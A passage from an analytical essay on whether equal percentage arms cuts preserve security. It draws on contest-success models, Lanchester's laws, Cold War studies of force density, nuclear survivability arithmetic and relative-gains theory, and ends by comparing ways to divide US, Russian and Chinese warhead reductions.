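Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to apply under nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that do not lose their effectiveness. He expected the difference form to apply where the losing side has refuges, information is poor, and the winner becomes tired or distracted. Under those conditions, a beaten side can keep something. In the ratio form, a side with no arms loses everything to an opponent with a single rifle. Hirshleifer thought this unrealistic, because even a conqueror who meets no resistance has to spend effort finding and extracting the spoils.

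He also objected that the ratio form rules out peace without arms. Suppose two unarmed states share a prize equally. In the ratio form, the first weapon raises its owner's share from half to everything, so someone will always buy it. In the difference form with *k* = 0.04, the first unit of arms adds about 1 per cent of the prize. If a unit costs 1 and the prize is worth 100 or less, neither side gains by arming. This is a serious objection to using the ratio form for complete disarmament, but a much weaker one for a cut of a tenth or even a half, which leaves both sides far from zero.

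Hirshleifer's other argument concerns forces that are nearly equal. He quotes the saying that God is on the side of the larger battalions, and infers that an extra unit should be worth most when it turns a slightly smaller army into a slightly larger one. The value of each extra unit should therefore rise until the two sides are equal and then fall, as it does in the difference form. In the ratio form, the value starts to fall before the sides are equal. With *m* = 3, this happens when the smaller army reaches 79 per cent of the larger one.

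Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, proves that no formula can have Hirshleifer's property if it is smooth, treats both sides alike, always rewards additional arms and depends only on the ratio of the two sides' arms. Only percentage changes count in such a formula, and the hundredth tank is a smaller percentage increase than the ninety-ninth. Anyone who accepts Hirshleifer's property therefore has to give up either the exact version of premise 2 or the smoothness of the formula.

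The practical conflict is smaller than the theorem suggests. When *m* is 10, the turning point in the ratio form comes at 98 per cent of the opponent's strength. Hirshleifer cites Trevor Dupuy's curves for battles between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, which generally have turning points close to equality but not exactly at it. Dupuy attributed the gap to the greater effectiveness of German units. A ratio form with a high *m* would produce similar curves.

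The difference form has its own implausible results when forces are large. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, asks whether two fighters against one should have the same chance of winning as 1,001 against 1,000, or as 2,000 against 1,000. In the difference form, two against one is equivalent to 1,001 against 1,000 because the larger side has one extra fighter in each. With *k* = 0.04, the larger side's chance is 0.51 in both, while 2,000 fighters are practically certain to beat 1,000. In the ratio form with *m* = 1, two against one and 2,000 against 1,000 both give 0.67, and 1,001 against 1,000 is almost exactly even. The ratio form is much more plausible for large armies that differ by a few soldiers.

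There is little evidence from actual battles. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) reports that the main data set covers battles since 1600, but for the Second World War it records only the ratio of the two sides' combat power. Researchers cannot use those entries to estimate the difference form, which needs actual numbers. The paper also reports that Hwang used a formula with both forms as limiting cases and concluded that the ratio form fits the European wars of the seventeenth century. This gives premise 2 some support, but from armies very unlike modern ones.

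Evidence from whole wars does not settle the matter either. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (Henderson and Bayer 2018) finds that states with greater military capabilities are more likely to win their wars. This supports the idea that relative strength matters, but the stronger side has the better chance in both forms.

### Skaperdas's axioms

Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, approached the choice from the other direction. He started with general properties, or axioms, that a contest might have and worked out which formulas satisfy them. Hwang lists five:

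- **Probability:** the chances of all contestants lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.
- **Monotonicity:** more arms improve a contestant's own chance and reduce the others' chances.
- **Anonymity:** only the amount of arms counts, and not who owns them.
- **Consistency:** the same rule governs a contest among some of the contestants as among all of them.
- **Independence:** the outcome between two contestants does not depend on the arms of a third who takes no part.

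Together these axioms imply that each contestant's chance is *f*(*C*) divided by the sum of *f*(*C*) for all contestants, where *f* is some increasing function of arms. One more axiom decides between the two forms. Only the ratio form remains if the chances must stay the same when everyone's arms are multiplied by the same number, and only the difference form remains if they must stay the same when the same amount is added to everyone's arms.

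The axiom that singles out the ratio form is premise 2 in mathematical language, so Skaperdas's result does not prove the premise. It does show that a government that accepts both the premise and the other five axioms must also accept the ratio form. *New contest success functions* (2014) characterises a family of formulas that satisfy a mixture of the two final axioms, and Jia and Skaperdas describe another formula that can be set anywhere between the two forms. At a midpoint setting where the stronger side's chance of winning also starts at 0.83, halving both forces would reduce it to 0.76, compared with 0.69 in the pure difference form.

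### Lanchester's laws of combat

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, described the course of a battle in equations during the First World War. Let *x* and *y* be the numbers of fighters on each side. If everyone can aim at an enemy, each side loses fighters at a speed proportional to the size of the other side:

d*x*/d*t* = −*by*

d*y*/d*t* = −*ax*

The coefficients *a* and *b* measure the two sides' effectiveness. The quantity *ax*² − *by*² therefore stays constant throughout the battle, which is why Lanchester called this result the square law. If both sides are equally effective, 100 fighters destroy 60 and have √(100² − 60²) = 80 left. If both sides halve their forces before the battle, 50 fighters destroy 30 and have 40 left. In both cases, the same side wins and four-fifths of its fighters survive.

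Under the square law, an army gains an advantage by concentrating its forces. Airminded's *The air strategist as business guru* (2006) gives the example of an army of 500 that comfortably defeats two armies of 250. If it fights them one after the other, it has about 354 soldiers left, according to the equations.

Lanchester's linear law covers fighting in which neither side can concentrate its fire, for instance because the enemy is hidden. Each side's losses depend on the numbers on both sides, since a crowded hiding place is easier to hit by chance. If both sides are equally effective, the difference *x* − *y* stays constant, so 100 against 60 leaves 40 survivors and, after both sides are halved, 50 against 30 leaves 20. The surviving share is 40 percent in both cases, which is lower than under the square law but likewise unaffected by the cut.

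Under Lanchester's equations, the larger of two equally effective forces is certain to win, so Hirshleifer treats them as the extreme case of the ratio form, in which *m* is infinite. Hwang considers this potentially misleading. The equations approximate a battle in which chance decides each casualty, and the approximation is good only when the armies are large and not too evenly matched.

Deep cuts can improve the weaker side's odds even when the ratio of forces stays the same, because chance matters more when forces are small. Suppose every surviving fighter is equally likely to inflict the next casualty. A force of 100 is then practically certain to beat a force of 60, but a force of 5 beats a force of 3 only about 89 per cent of the time.

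### When neither side wins

All of these formulas assume that someone wins. Jia and Skaperdas discuss a version by Pavlo Blavatskyy in which a battle can end in a draw. They suggest thinking of nature as a third contestant with a fixed military capacity, whose victory is a draw. Suppose nature's capacity is equivalent to 40 units:

| Forces | A wins | B wins | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 against 60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
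| 50 against 30 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

A is still 1.67 times as likely to win as B, but A's chance of avoiding defeat rises from 0.70 to 0.75 and B's from 0.50 to 0.58. Two security seekers would therefore both be safer. This would support the Nobel laureates' claim that everyone gains security, even without friendlier relations.

The gain depends on the obstacles staying the same size while the armies shrink, as a sea or a mountain range would. Jia and Skaperdas also give a formula in which the chance of a draw depends only on the ratio of forces, so a proportional cut has no effect.

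### Three states

The ratio form extends to more than two states. Each state's chance of winning is its *C*ᵐ divided by the sum of *C*ᵐ for all the states. Suppose A has 100 units, B has 60 and C has 40, and *m* is 1.

| | A | B | C | A's chance | B's chance | C's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| All three cut by half | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
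| Only A and B cut by half | 50 | 30 | 40 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

A cut by all three also keeps the balance between any alliances they might form. B and C together match A both before the cut, at 100 units per side, and after it, at 50. A and B together have four times as much as C before and after. Nobody has to predict who will side with whom, which is useful because alliances can change faster than arsenals.

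Allies may fight less effectively apart than together, but equal percentage cuts still leave the balance of power unchanged. With *m* = 2, B and C have an even chance against A if they pool their forces. If they fight as separate contestants, the chance that one of them beats A is only 0.34. Neither probability changes when all three cut their forces by the same percentage.

If only A and B disarm, each keeps the same chance of winning a war between just the two of them. But C, which was weaker than B, is now stronger, and B and C together have 70 units against A's 50. The same would happen on a smaller scale if India and Pakistan cut their budgets by a tenth and China did not. By SIPRI's figures for 2025, the ratio of Chinese to Indian spending would rise from 3.6 to 4.1.

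Skaperdas's independence axiom leaves out part of this problem, since it makes the outcome of a war between A and B depend only on their own arms. B may also have to keep part of its army on the border with C. If that border needs 20 units both before and after a 50% cut, B can send 40 units against A's 100 before the cut but only 10 against A's 50 afterwards. A cut that included C might reduce the number of troops B needs there.

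### From smaller budgets to equal strength

The formulas compare military capacity, while an agreement limits things that governments can count, such as tanks or dollars. Jia and Skaperdas treat soldiers and weapons as inputs to military capacity, just as labour and machines are inputs to a factory's output. A proportional cut in inputs preserves the ratio of capacities only if it reduces both sides' capacity by the same percentage.

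Fixed costs can make equal percentage cuts change the balance of power. Suppose each rival must spend 20 units on headquarters, radar and border posts before it can put any forces in the field. Budgets of 100 and 60 then buy fighting forces of 80 and 40, a ratio of 2 to 1. If both budgets fall by half, the forces fall to 30 and 10, a ratio of 3 to 1. In the ratio form with *m* = 1, the stronger side's chance of winning rises from 0.67 to 0.75. The proportional cut therefore favours the stronger side, whereas in the difference form it favours the weaker side.

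Quality also matters, and governments choose what to cut. Ralph Rotte and Christoph Schmidt, whose results Jia and Skaperdas report, estimated what helped attackers win battles after 1600. Better leadership raised the attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points, while an increase of one in the force ratio added about 5. The historians who rated the leaders already knew who had won, so the leadership estimate may be too high. Still, a state that retires old tanks will probably lose less strength than one that stops training its officers, even if both cut spending by the same percentage.

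Premise 2 therefore requires three conditions. The outcome of a conflict must depend on the ratio of the rivals' military strength, the agreed cut must reduce each rival's strength by the same percentage, and every state that matters to the balance must take part. No real group of rivals will meet all three conditions exactly, but small departures change the balance little when the cut is also small. A 10% cut lowers the stronger side's chance of winning from 0.83 to 0.81 in the difference form and raises it from 0.667 to 0.673 in the example with fixed costs.

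Campaigners who propose cuts of about that size can therefore rely on the premise as an approximation without knowing which formula is right. But they cannot keep relying on it if the cut is repeated indefinitely, because seven successive cuts of a tenth would reduce forces by more than half. After cuts that deep, the choice of formula matters a great deal, and so do studies of thinly held fronts and small nuclear arsenals.

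## What changes when armed forces become small

Under Premise 1, a state's safety depends on its strength relative to its rivals. The premise fails if a state needs some minimum number of soldiers or weapons however few its rival has. An equal percentage cut could then take both states below the minimum without changing the ratio between them. Military planners have worried about this most for armies that defend long fronts and for small nuclear arsenals.

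### The minimum density of a front

During the Cold War, many Western officers and analysts believed that a defender needed about one division for every 25 to 30 km of front. They argued that an attacker would have to fight slowly through prepared positions if the front was held at that density or higher, but that mobile forces could break through a thinner defense and surround the defenders from behind. *Defense at Low Force Levels* (Biddle, Gray and colleagues, 1991) reports that most supporters of this view thought the minimum did not depend on the size of the attacking army. On this view, a defender with as many troops as its enemy could still lose if it had too few for the length of its front.

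The argument depends on how many attackers fit on a piece of ground. Units that crowd together get in each other's way and make easy targets for artillery. *Variables Affecting Central-Region Stability* (Davis, Howe and colleagues, 1989), a note from the American research organisation RAND, puts the limit at about six divisions on a 25 km sector of open country. Suppose two rivals have 30 divisions each along a 750 km front. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it places one division in every 25 km sector. The attacker gathers six divisions opposite one of them and outnumbers the defender there by 6 to 1. If both sides then halve their armies, the defender has only half a division in each sector, but the attacker can still gather six. Its local advantage rises to 12 to 1, although the two armies are still equal overall.

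RAND's *Conventional Arms Control Revisited*, a 1987 note by James Thomson and Nanette Gantz, connected this idea to arms control, and much of the later debate followed from it. Thomson and Robert Blackwill, a former American ambassador to the force reduction talks, set out conditions for a safe reduction in a newspaper article, *A Countdown for Conventional Arms Control* (Blackwill and Thomson, 1987). They proposed a common ceiling of 20,000 tanks for each alliance between the Atlantic and the Urals. By their count, the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact would have to give up about 30,000 tanks (60 per cent) and NATO about 4,000 (17 per cent). They wrote that, according to RAND's analysis, NATO could safely make its share of the cuts only if the Pact cut this deeply. A trade of one American division for six Soviet ones would not have satisfied them, because the Pact had about 200 divisions and NATO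 had few in reserve to stop a breakthrough.

NATO's planners called the lowest safe density of forces the "operational minimum", but they had no agreed way to calculate it. Davis and colleagues found rules of thumb whose results differed by a factor of three. One rule required a division for every 25 km of the whole 750 km front, plus half as many again in reserve, for a total of 45 divisions. Another required a division for every 30 km of only the 300 km that suited an attack, plus the same proportion in reserve, for a total of 15. NATO expected to field about 50 divisions in the first month of a war, so it could have given up 10 per cent of them under the first rule and 70 per cent under the second.

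Their own estimate was about 27 divisions, each as strong as an American armoured division, with roughly 8,000 tanks in total. NATO could field about 40 by the same measure, which left room for a cut of about a third. They called the estimate illustrative and thought reasonable people could put the figure between the low 20s and the mid 30s.

They also ran preliminary simulations with only 18 such divisions on each side. In theory NATO could still defend itself, though in some scenarios it would have to give ground temporarily while it moved troops to the threatened sector. A small lead became much more dangerous at that level. If the Pact mobilised faster and attacked with 1.5 times NATO's strength, it could reach local odds of 3 or 4 to 1 on three or four large sectors of the front, compared with only one or two if forces were equal.

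### A theory without a threshold

Biddle and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, accept that thin fronts help attackers but deny that the defence collapses at a fixed density. They treat a campaign as a race in which the attacker concentrates its forces at one point and tries to break through before the defender's reserves arrive. Every cut thins the defender's front line but leaves the first wave of the attack the same size, so the attacker begins the race further ahead.

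Small numbers also hurt the attacker. It has fewer troops to follow the first wave, and it must guard the sides of the corridor it has opened, where its line is thin and easy to break. If neither side has any troops, neither can take ground. Clausewitz, whom Biddle and colleagues quote, observed that an invader might march to Moscow with 500,000 men but never with 50,000, even if the odds were better in the second case.

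A defender can also change how it fights. At low density it should spread its positions over a greater depth, keep more of its army in reserve and use more of that reserve for counterattacks. Its forward units should withdraw earlier and fight again further back. These changes give up some territory to gain time.

To test these ideas, Biddle and colleagues ran controlled experiments in JANUS, a detailed combat simulation from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. They then put the theory's equations into a simpler model of a whole campaign. Agreement with JANUS is weaker evidence than agreement with real battles, because JANUS has its own assumptions. The distances in the table are therefore more useful for comparing scenarios than for predicting a war. "Treaty limits" means the equal ceilings that the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe set for the two alliances.

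| Scenario | Attacker's strength as a multiple of NATO's | Ground the attacker gains (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Forces of 1988 | 1.65 | 72 |
| Both alliances at treaty limits | 1.0 | 31 |
| Both at half of treaty limits | 1.0 | 54 |
| Both at a quarter of treaty limits | 1.0 | 52 |
| Soviet Union alone, both sides at treaty limits | 0.66 | 3 |
| Soviet Union alone, both sides at a quarter | 0.66 | 8 |
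| Soviet Union alone at its limit, NATO at half | 1.3 | 116 |

The second and third rows describe a proportional reduction of 50 per cent between equal rivals. The attacker gains 23 km more than before, so the defender is somewhat less safe, but its line holds. A further halving makes almost no difference. The ratio matters far more than the size of the armies. When the Soviet Union attacks alone, cutting both sides by three quarters increases NATO's loss of ground by 5 km, while cutting NATO alone by half increases it by 113 km. The last row also supports RAND's warning about small leads, since an advantage of 1.3 to 1 does more damage to a thin defence than 1.65 to 1 did to a dense one.

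These results assume that the defender adapts. When Biddle and colleagues made the defender keep roughly the same depth at every force level, the attacker broke through as soon as the defending army fell slightly below its 1988 size. The attacker would also break through if both sides halved their forces and NATO kept the methods that suited the treaty limits. A minimum density therefore does exist for an army that does not change its methods. Biddle and colleagues think armies would change them, because modern forces already practise withdrawal and counterattack and would only have to shift the emphasis.

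A country with little space behind its border has more trouble adapting to smaller forces. Pakistan had half as many troops as NATO on a frontier twice as long. Lahore, its second-largest city, is only about 25 km from India, so a plan that gives up 50 km before stopping the enemy would be of little use there. Early warning can make up for some of the missing depth. In the campaign model, force density hardly mattered over a wide range once the defender knew 36 hours in advance where the attack would come. Such warning is hard to get because an attacker can send its leading units down another road at the last moment.

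Other analysts wanted to restructure the army. In *How Low Can NATO Go?*, Conetta and Knight (1990) explain why planners did not expect NATO's needs to fall in proportion to the Pact's forces. A smaller Pact could attack in fewer places at once, but NATO would still not know which ones. Conetta and Knight favoured a "spider-and-web" defence, in which light infantry watches the whole area, lays mines and delays the enemy, while a small mobile force moves within this web. In their example, an American corps goes from 27 mobile battalions to 11 and works with 33 German infantry battalions, most of them made up largely of reservists. A treaty that cut infantry and tanks by the same percentage would hinder this change.

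The collapse of the Warsaw Pact gave NATO another kind of depth. Davis and Howe (1990), in *Planning for Long-Term Security in Central Europe*, expected Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary to form a buffer that would rule out a surprise attack in either direction. They recommended reducing forces to about half of the treaty limits, provided that the parties also limited forces outside the region so that nobody could bring them in later.

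### How many nuclear weapons survive

A nuclear arsenal deters a first strike (a surprise attack on the weapons themselves) if enough of it would survive to do unacceptable damage in return. That damage depends on how many warheads reach their targets. Starting with more warheads than its enemy would not make up for a country's loss of 50 cities.

Suppose both rivals keep their missiles in silos, with one warhead on each missile, and a warhead has a nine in ten chance of destroying the silo it attacks. If each side has 1,000 missiles, about 100 of the victim's survive a first strike, compared with about 10 if each side has 100. The ratio of the arsenals and the share that survives are the same in both cases, but in the second the victim can retaliate with only a tenth as many weapons.

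If a tenth of its warheads would survive a first strike, a government that thinks 50 survivors are enough can cut from 1,000 warheads to 500 without losing any safety. Below 500 it starts to lose the ability to deter. A missile defence that can stop 20 warheads makes little difference against 100 survivors, but it could stop all of 10. Luck also matters more in small arsenals. With 20 missiles on each side and the same survival rate, there is a 12 per cent chance that none would survive a first strike, assuming that each attacking warhead succeeds or fails independently. In a crisis both governments would then have a reason to fire first, since the one that waited might have no missiles left.

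The usual reply is to make the weapons hard to find. Suppose trucks carry the missiles around an area of 20,000 square kilometres, and each incoming warhead destroys everything within 18 square kilometres. An attacker that does not know where the trucks are can cover 90 per cent of the area with 1,000 warheads, but only 9 per cent with 100.

| Missiles on each side | Survivors in silos | Survivors on trucks |
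|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 500 | 50 | 275 |
| 300 | 30 | 219 |
| 100 | 10 | 91 |

When weapons are hidden on trucks, halving both arsenals nearly triples the number that survive an attack, because the attack shrinks but the area they can hide in does not. Even after a 90 per cent cut, almost as many survive as with no cut. This advantage disappears if the attacker can track the trucks, because it then needs only one warhead per truck.

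Submarines at sea are even harder to find. In 1997 the US National Academy of Sciences suggested that the United States and Russia should eventually keep about 300 warheads each. Kilgour and Zagare (2001), in *The Impact of Conventional Force Reductions on Strategic Deterrence*, find the Academy's proposed mix of 200 on land and 100 on submarines plausible. If a tenth of the land-based warheads survive an attack and all the submarines are at sea, 120 warheads remain, more than the 100 that would survive out of 1,000 in silos. If half the submarines are in port and the attacker destroys them, 70 remain.

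A fleet cannot shrink indefinitely and still provide this protection. Britain has four missile submarines so that at least one can always be on patrol while others are under repair or in training. With one or two, it would probably sometimes have none at sea, even if every rival had made the same percentage cut.

### When a cut crosses the line

Kilgour and Zagare use game theory to ask when a reduction makes deterrence fail. In their basic model, a challenger can accept the present situation or try to take something from a defender, who then resists or gives in. Let *g* be what the challenger gains if the defender gives in, *c* what it loses if there is a conflict, and *p* the probability that the defender resists. The challenger holds back if its expected loss is at least as large as its expected gain:

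*pc* ≥ (1 − *p*)*g*, which is the same as *p* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *c*)

Suppose a challenger gains 20 if the defender yields and loses 180 if the defender resists. Deterrence then works if the challenger sees at least a 10 per cent chance of resistance. If cuts in forces reduce the loss to 90, the required chance rises to 18 per cent. A further reduction to 45 raises it to 31 per cent. If the challenger sees a 25 per cent chance of resistance, the defender is safe after the first cut but not after the second. Reductions can therefore appear harmless for a long time before deterrence suddenly fails.

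On this basis, Kilgour and Zagare support cutting nuclear arsenals to the minimum that still clearly deters. They reject the view of many earlier theorists that deterrence needs far more weapons than it would take to destroy the enemy. Their model gives no number for the minimum, and they claim no special insight into it. The minimum depends on what the challenger believes, and a government that does not know what it is has good reason to keep well above it.

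The ratio of forces is not part of the condition, so it matters only if it changes the challenger's costs or its expectation that the defender will resist. In a conventional war, an equal percentage cut might leave both roughly unchanged. In a nuclear war, the challenger's costs depend on how many warheads survive, so premise 1 no longer holds once few survive.

Cuts in conventional forces can weaken nuclear deterrence as well. A government may try to save money by keeping fewer troops and threatening a nuclear response to any attack, as the United States did in the 1950s under the doctrine of massive retaliation. Such a response would be devastating, but few challengers would expect a nuclear war over a border raid. Kilgour and Zagare conclude that these threats generally fail to prevent smaller conflicts, which can then escalate. They support a promise never to use nuclear weapons first,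 but only if states keep substantial conventional forces.

Kilgour and Zagare are mainly thinking of cuts by the defender. They suggest that Hitler took Britain's disarmament in the 1930s as a sign that Britain was unwilling to fight. A state that disarms in exchange for an equal cut by its rival gives a weaker sign that it is unwilling to fight, and the rival has fewer troops with which to test that state's resolve.

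### Needs that do not shrink with a rival's forces

Armed forces also do work that has little to do with any rival's strength. A navy that patrols a long coast against smugglers and illegal fishing must cover the same coast even if its rival halves its fleet. Suppose A has 100 ships and needs 40 for its coast, while B has 60 and needs 10. A then has 60 ships to use against B's 50. If both halve their fleets and keep up their patrols, A has only 10 ships to use against B's 20, so B gains the advantage. A could recall its patrols in a war, but that would leave its coast unwatched.

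The two could instead apply the percentage only to the ships they do not need for patrols. Halving those would leave A with 30 and B with 25, which preserves the ratio of 1.2 to 1. A would finish with 70 ships in all and B with 35. But each government would then have a reason to exaggerate the length of coast it has to guard.

Internal security raises the same problem, since Nigeria needs soldiers to fight insurgents whatever its neighbours do. Biddle and colleagues claim only that there is no minimum troop density for defence against a concentrated ground attack. They leave open whether an army needs some minimum number of troops to keep infiltrators from crossing a border or to supply its units efficiently.

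A state with allies has to plan for their rivals as well as its own. If the United States and China made equal cuts and Russia made none, the United States would have to meet the same obligations in Europe with a smaller force. Allies may also read a cut as a sign that their protector is leaving. Blackwill and Thomson warned that a proposal to begin with American reductions would have that effect in Europe, where many governments already feared the United States was starting to withdraw.

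## Which ratio to keep, and who gains more from the savings

Premise 4 is that rivals can agree on which ratio of strength to keep. The ratio they already have is the obvious choice for a proportional cut. But each rival also has to accept what the others may do with the money they save, and a state that expects to be stronger in ten years has little reason to settle for its present position.

### The relative-gains argument

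Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that insecure states ask who will gain more from an agreement, as well as whether both sides will benefit. If the gains are split two to one, the state with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other. Political scientists call this the problem of relative gains, meaning one party's gains from an agreement compared with its rival's.

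Liberal scholars of the 1980s thought that international institutions could help states cooperate, mainly by making it harder to cheat. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that a state might refuse a deal even if it was sure that everyone would honour it. He expressed a state's satisfaction with a deal as

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how much the state minds a gap between them. If *k* is 1, the state accepts a deal only if its partner gains less than twice as much as it does. If *k* is 4, it refuses as soon as the partner gains a quarter more. An equal split passes for any value of *k*, since the gap is then zero.

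Grieco described states as anxious not to fall behind, but under the formula they also benefit from getting ahead. With *k* = 1, a state would rather gain 4 while its partner gains nothing than have both gain 5. Such a state resembles the greedy state of earlier sections more than a security seeker.

Few realists think that states care only about relative gains. The Open University's *China and the USA* explains that many expect states to care more about them when dealing with a powerful, hostile rival than with anyone else. The same course notes that states concerned only with relative capabilities would agree only to changes that preserved their relative position. A proportional arms cut would preserve it. The relative-gains argument usually counts against cooperation, but it seems to favour proportional cuts, at least when applied to the weapons rather than the savings.

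### When a gap becomes dangerous

In 1991, Robert Powell offered an explanation of why states would mind a rival gaining more than they do. The states in his model care only about their own total gains over two rounds. In the first round they can cooperate or cheat. Afterwards either can attack the other, with better prospects if it gained more in the first round. When the losses from fighting are low enough for war to be worthwhile, cooperation that leaves one state ahead breaks down, because the other expects that advantage to be used against it later. When the losses are too high, the same states, with the same preferences, can accept an unequal split.

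The ratio form of the contest success function illustrates this. Suppose two equal rivals each hold half of a territory worth 100, and an agreement raises A's strength to 60 and B's to 50. A would now win a war with probability 60/110, or about 0.55, so fighting for the whole territory is worth about 54.5 to A before costs, compared with the 50 it already holds. A therefore gains from attacking only if the war costs it less than about 4.5. If the cost is well above that, B has no reason to worry about the gap.

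On this reasoning, nuclear powers should care little about who saves more from a joint cut, since a war between them would do far more damage than any territory is worth. They might still care if they thought the richer or better-armed side would win a crisis that stopped short of war.

Duncan Snidal, also writing in 1991, showed that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. Take the extreme case of states that care only about how much more they gain than the average of the others. Two of them make a deal that gives each 5:

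| Number of states | Relative gain of each partner | Relative gain of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 − 5 = 0 | (no outsiders) |
| 3 | 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 | −5 |
| 5 | 5 − 1.25 = 3.75 | −2.5 |

With only two states, neither has any reason to sign an agreement. Once there is a third, two states that sign one both gain on the outsider, which then has a reason to seek deals of its own. Grieco disputed Snidal's assumptions in a 1993 exchange, and Snidal answered with a further proof that the result did not depend on them.

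Snidal's reasoning suits trade better than disarmament. Trade puts two partners ahead of a third state, but disarming together weakens them militarily relative to it, even though they have more money to spend. Including every state removes that danger, but it also removes the advantage over outsiders that made states in the model willing to cooperate. A larger number of states may therefore make arms agreements harder to reach.

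### Equal cuts bring unequal relief

Suppose two states each spend 10 a year on arms, one from an income of 100 and the other from an income of 50. If both halve their spending, each saves 5, which is 5 per cent of the richer state's income and 10 per cent of the poorer state's. The poorer state gains more relative to its income because it was spending a larger share of that income on arms.

Whether this is a relative gain depends on how the two governments measure it. In dollars, both states gain the same amount. As a share of income, the poorer state gains twice as much, and a richer state with Grieco's *k* at 1 would be indifferent to the deal. If each state invests its savings at a return of 10 per cent, its income rises by 0.5 every year. After twenty years, ignoring compound interest and all other growth, the incomes are 110 and 60, and the ratio between them has fallen from 2:1 to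 1.83:1.

The richer state also has an advantage, because it can rearm faster. Suppose each state has an arsenal worth 100 and can add arms worth a fifth of its income in a year of crisis.

| Cut in both arsenals | Richer state after a year of rearming | Poorer state after a year of rearming | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 110 | 1.09 |
| 50 per cent | 70 | 60 | 1.17 |
| 90 per cent | 30 | 20 | 1.50 |

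The cut is proportional in every row, but the smaller the arsenals, the more the balance depends on factories and money, which the agreement does not limit. The poorer state may therefore resist deep cuts, even though it would save a larger share of its income than its rival would. Its case is stronger if the two sides could rearm before anyone else could intervene.

How governments spend the savings also matters. If the richer state puts its 5 into chips, satellites and drones, half of that spending might also add to its military strength. If the poorer state puts its 5 into roads and clinics, perhaps a tenth would. Their effective military spending would then be 7.5 and 5.5, a ratio of 1.36 to 1, although their official budgets were still equal. Paying half of the savings into a common fund, as the Nobel laureates proposed, would lower the ratio to 1.19 to 1. That is a good argument for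 the fund, in addition to its intended purpose of relieving pandemics and poverty. However, a fund cannot stop a government from moving other money into the same technologies.

### Why a rising state may prefer to wait

A proportional cut preserves the current ratio of strength between rivals, as if that ratio were the right one. The stronger state will usually like that, but a state that has been catching up will see the agreement as stopping it before it has caught up.

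*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) makes a similar point about the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed a status quo that China had largely imposed after the 1962 war. Some goodwill followed, but China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted. Agreeing to keep an existing division is still a choice about who gets what, and it leaves the party that was worse off in the same position.

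China's nuclear arsenal shows how much a state can gain by delaying a proportional cut. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, puts China's growth at about 100 warheads a year since 2023. If all three countries halved their arsenals now, China would keep about 300. If China first kept growing at that rate for five years while the others added none, it would have about 1,100 warheads and keep 550 after the same cut. The American and Russian arsenals would then each be about 4.5 times as large as China's, instead of more than eight times.

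In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), James Fearon explains why such delays can last a long time. He models cooperation in two stages, in which states first hold out for the deal they prefer and then have to keep the one they chose. Earlier theorists had stressed that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a cheat has more to lose. Fearon agrees, but finds that this expectation also gives states more reason to hold out for better terms. Suppose better terms are worth $2 billion a year to a state, and holding out for them costs it $4 billion a year. It then pays to hold out for at most two and a half years if the agreement will last five years, but for up to fifteen if it will last thirty. The state that suffers less from having no agreement can hold out longer, but neither knows for sure which of them that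 is. Fearon thinks this kind of standoff may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than the older theory does.

Waiting is risky for the rising state because the leader may respond by building more. The leader also has a reason to compromise if it expects its advantage to shrink. In the Chinese case, a deal that left the United States and Russia with 2,500 warheads each and China with 400 would set the ratio at 6.25. That is worse for the leaders than the present ratio but better than the one they might face in five years, and China would get some of the improvement without paying for the build-up.

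Any rule that starts from present arsenals also gives governments a reason to enlarge them before the talks. A state that expects a 20 per cent cut can first build up by 25 per cent and end where it started. Negotiators can prevent this by choosing a baseline date in the past, but they must then agree on what each state had at that time.

### Three rules and the case for each

Each of the main ways to divide a reduction appeals to a different idea of fairness.

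With a proportional cut, no government has to justify its present forces, and none can complain that a rival gave up a smaller share. The objection is that it rewards whoever armed most in the past. Equal percentage cuts may also be riskier for the side with fewer weapons. The United States would be far above any plausible minimum deterrent with 2,500 warheads, while China with 300 would have to be much more careful about how many could survive an attack.

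A **common ceiling** gives every state the same right to arm. This suits governments that regard a permanently lower limit as an insult, as many in Japan did after the naval treaty of 1922. But the most heavily armed state makes all or most of the cuts, while the others are allowed to build up to the limit. Equal forces also do not make states equally safe if they have different numbers of enemies and allies.

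Under a **leader-cuts-first rule**, the states with the largest arsenals reduce them before anyone else has to accept limits. Its defenders argue that those states created most of the danger and can most easily give something up. The rule's weakness is that the leaders disarm at once in return for a promise that the others will join later, when they will be relatively stronger and may need an agreement less.

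The table applies these rules to the three largest nuclear arsenals, with totals rounded to 5,000, 5,000 and 600. The last column compares the American arsenal with those of Russia and China together.

| Rule | United States | Russia | China | US to China | US to Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5,000 | 5,000 | 600 | 8.3 | 0.89 |
| All three cut by half | 2,500 | 2,500 | 300 | 8.3 | 0.89 |
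| US and Russia cut 2,000 each, China stops growing | 3,000 | 3,000 | 600 | 5.0 | 0.83 |
| Only the US cuts 2,000, China stops growing | 3,000 | 5,000 | 600 | 5.0 | 0.54 |
| Ceiling of 2,500, China stays put | 2,500 | 2,500 | 600 | 4.2 | 0.81 |
| Ceiling of 2,500, China builds up to it | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

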